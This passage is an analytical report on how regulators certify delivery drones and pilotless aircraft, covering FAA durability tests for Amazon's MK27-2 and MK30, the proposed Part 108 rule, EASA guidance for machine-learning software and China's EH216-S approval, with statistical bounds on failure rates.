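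This test can penalise caution, because a drone that detects a fault and lands safely in an empty field fails it. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, asked the FAA not to count a landing in a safe place as a failure, since some drones land early to avoid losing control. The FAA kept the rule. The coalition also asked the FAA not to restart the count automatically after one failure if the manufacturer could find the cause and prove a fix. The FAA replied that applicants had to accumulate successful flight hours and that it did not intend to require analysis.

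The manufacturer tests faults separately. It has to show that the drone stays under control and within its area after losing a motor, its radio link or its satellite position, among other failures. These demonstrations resemble the runs used to estimate a coverage probability, but the manufacturer does not have to give a success rate or the probability that each fault will occur. If the drone does not need its emergency equipment in normal flight, the manufacturer only has to show that carrying the equipment does no harm, not that it works.

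Regulators treat weather as a set of limits. During the tests, the drone has to withstand the winds in its operating envelope. The manufacturer can either protect the drone against rain, snow and ice or accept a ban on flying in them, and neither option requires an estimate of how often they will occur.

The number of hours depends on the intended use. The FAA would ask for fewer hours for a drone used on farms than for the same drone delivering packages in a city, but the criteria give no figure for either. The FAA first planned to base the hours on population density, then decided it was a poor guide. A drone can cross a city along a strip of parkland with few people, and an industrial area where almost nobody lives may be crowded during working hours.

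This route is open only to drones that the FAA considers low-risk. ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), an FAA-sponsored university study, lists the conditions. They include staying below 400 feet, keeping away from open-air crowds and having no more than 25,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy. The MK27-2 has about 14,200 foot-pounds at 60 knots and its maximum weight of 89 pounds.

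### How much the test hours show

Amazon published test hours for the MK30, which has a different approval from the MK27-2. According to the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* on deliveries in Detroit, the MK30 flies under an air carrier's certificate and an exemption from the usual aircraft certificate. The MK27-2 criteria therefore do not show which failures the FAA allowed in the MK30's tests.

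Amazon reports 1,070 flight hours, of which the last 360 were FAA certification flights. It does not give the number of failures. If there were none in the 360 hours, then by the zero-failure rule the failure rate is below about 1 in 120 hours at 95 per cent confidence. Including all 1,070 hours would lower this upper bound to about 1 in 360 hours, but the early flights were on a tether or inside a cage, and the design was still in development.

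SORA would require a drone with a parachute to have no more than one loss of control per 10,000 flight hours over a suburb. Demonstrating that rate would take 83 times as many hours as the certification flights. The MK30 may be that reliable, but the published hours are too few to show it. Amazon also relies on the aircraft's design and on a separate computer that can hand over to a backup controller. It says the design has no single point of failure that could cause a loss of control.

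The crashes at Pendleton in December 2024 happened about two months after the approval. Amazon had tested the drone for light rain by submerging its spinning motors and spraying it from different angles. Neither those tests nor more certification hours could have covered the later software update.

Matternet's M2 was the first delivery drone to complete the FAA's type certification. Matternet announced in May 2020 that it could begin durability and reliability testing, and in September 2022 that the M2 had received its certificate after a four-year evaluation (Matternet, 2022). An operator with an air carrier certificate can now fly the M2 without an exemption (Aerospace America, *Matternet manufactures M2 drone for deliveries in health care, other industries*).

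Other manufacturers have found the process slow. ASSURE's researchers followed several applicants for 23 months. The original estimate for the whole process was 90 days, but after two and a half years the researchers knew of only a few companies that had reached the main flight tests. The FAA sometimes took more than three months to review a document, and it changed templates after applicants had completed them. Some applicants dropped out. The FAA (2024) published criteria for Wing's Hummingbird, a drone weighing about 15 pounds, more than five years after the company applied.

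### The proposed Part 108 rule

The FAA's proposed Part 108, published in August 2025, would replace much of this case-by-case work for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. It would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying no higher than 400 feet. The manufacturer would test the drone and declare that it meets FAA-accepted industry standards, instead of obtaining a type certificate. Operators would face stricter conditions over more densely populated areas.

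The proposal uses population density and height as limits, not as terms in a probability calculation. It assumes that a drone meeting accepted standards is safe enough for its category. Whether that is true depends largely on how demanding the standards are, which the FAA would have to judge when accepting them.

The proposal would also change right-of-way rules by sometimes requiring crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. There would be exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

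This change in right of way gives a pilot the duty to avoid a drone but does not make the pilot more likely to do so. The Air Line Pilots Association had already told the FAA, in its comments on the MK27-2, that pilots of crewed aircraft do not easily see most drones. A drone that relies on radio broadcasts to detect traffic may also fail to detect an aircraft without a transmitter. Suppose the pilot of such an aircraft sees the drone in time in one of every ten encounters that would otherwise end in a collision. The change then prevents at most a tenth of those collisions, unless the drone can also detect the aircraft with a camera or radar.

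The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations has had the final rule since 10 July. The legal deadline was 7 December, and Ryan reported the next day that the review was still under way (*FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026).

### Europe's proposals for learned software

SORA and the FAA's tests apply to a whole drone, whatever software it uses. EASA is also writing requirements for machine learning itself. In response to the European Union's AI Act, its proposal NPA 2025-07 sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA expects the proposed rules to maintain the current level of safety.

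The proposal covers software that assists people and software that works with them as a team. An aircraft that makes its own decisions without a pilot would normally fall into a further category, advanced automation. EASA extended its guidance to that category in a non-binding concept paper in June 2026. A company seeking approval for a pilotless aircraft therefore has an indication of what EASA will want, but no settled requirements to meet.

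Under EASA's second concept paper, from March 2024, the applicant defines the conditions in which the software will operate, chooses performance measures and tests the trained model on data not used in training. The applicant must also give a quantified guarantee of generalisation, meaning a limit on how badly the model could perform on new data from the same conditions.

Statistical theory provides several such limits. One of the simplest uses Hoeffding's inequality. With n independent test images, at 95 per cent confidence,

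true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 ÷ 2n).

TaxiNet, the taxiing network, put the aircraft in the wrong band in 37.6 per cent of 11,108 images. With that many images, the last term adds a margin of 1.2 percentage points. If the images were independent and representative of the taxiways where the aircraft will operate, the true error rate would be no more than 38.8 per cent. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.5 million images.

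This gives a regulator a measured performance with a stated uncertainty, which ordinary software standards do not. But the measurement is an error rate per image, and the TaxiNet studies showed that such a rate does not determine how often the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The safety assessment of the whole aircraft has to link the two rates.

The aviation standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are writing a joint process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. It would specify how developers should manage data, train models and verify the results, a role roughly like that of DO-178C for conventional software. The standard was still a draft when EASA published its proposal in November 2025. Until the authorities recognise a finished standard, each applicant has to agree much of its method with the authority.

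### China's approval of the EH216-S

In October 2023 the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) issued a type certificate for EHang's EH216-S, a two-seat electric multicopter that carries passengers without a pilot on board. It flies a planned route automatically while staff on the ground supervise. In March 2025 the first operators received certificates to carry paying passengers.

Existing rules did not fit such an aircraft, so the CAAC wrote special conditions for it and published them in February 2022. They cover its structure, propulsion and flight performance, as well as the data link and ground station. Outsiders can therefore read what EHang had to show, but they cannot judge how well EHang showed it, because the safety assessment, the failure rates behind it and the full test results are not public.

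EHang said that the aircraft had made more than 40,000 test flights. If all of them had used the final design and none had a dangerous failure, the failure rate would be below about 1 in 13,000 flights at 95 per cent confidence. But flights made during development did not use the final design, and we cannot tell from the total alone whether any flight had a dangerous failure. Because the flights are short, the rate per hour would be higher than the rate per flight.

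Other authorities keep much of the evidence confidential too. When a commenter asked the FAA how long an MK27-2 would last and what inspections it would need, the FAA declined to answer because the information belonged to Amazon. Unlike the MK27-2, the EH216-S carries passengers, so outsiders have more reason to want the evidence for it.

### The argument over numbers and process

The National Academies' 2018 report criticised the FAA for assessing drone risks with largely qualitative and subjective methods. Its committee found that the results were not repeatable, predictable or transparent, and that fear of making a mistake had made the agency too conservative. The committee recommended that the FAA use quantitative, probabilistic risk analysis where possible, and weigh the benefits of drone flights along with their dangers.

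The criticism still applied to the MK27-2 criteria, published four years later. One commenter asked how the number of test hours related to the operating environment, and wanted assurance that the FAA would treat all applicants equally. Another asked whether the tests were meant to demonstrate a numerical safety target. The FAA gave neither a formula nor a target in reply. Its web page, *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*, describes the criteria as providing a level of safety equivalent to existing standards for other aircraft. Without a target rate or a required number of hours, an outsider cannot check that claim.

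Others thought the FAA relied too much on test flights and too little on evidence of how companies develop their products. EASA suggested requiring a structured development process for critical software. Two commenters wanted DO-178C, and the Air Line Pilots Association wanted the system safety analysis required for crewed aircraft. The FAA refused to require any of these, although it may accept DO-178C as one option. It argued that testing the whole drone gave enough confidence for a small, low-risk aircraft.

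The case for process evidence is strongest for rare errors. Suppose a mistake in the software causes a crash once in 10,000 flight hours. A 360-hour test has about a 96 per cent chance of missing it. An engineer who traces each requirement through the code might find the mistake in an afternoon, and could also notice that a requirement was missing. But this review doesn't give the authority a failure rate to compare with a limit.

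Process evidence is also harder to produce for companies that have not built aircraft before, and most of the applicants in the ASSURE study were not aviation companies. Several had no access to the detailed drawings that the FAA wanted for parts they had bought. A large manufacturer can require such documents from its suppliers, but a small company buying motors from a catalogue usually cannot. Strict process rules could therefore exclude a reliable drone because the applicant cannot document its parts.

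The FAA could meet some of the National Academies' criticism by publishing the test hours it requires for each type of operation, and the hours flown and failures recorded for each approved drone. Anyone could then work out the highest failure rate consistent with the tests, and applicants could see whether the FAA had treated them alike. The FAA would not need to calculate a probability for a whole mission to do this.
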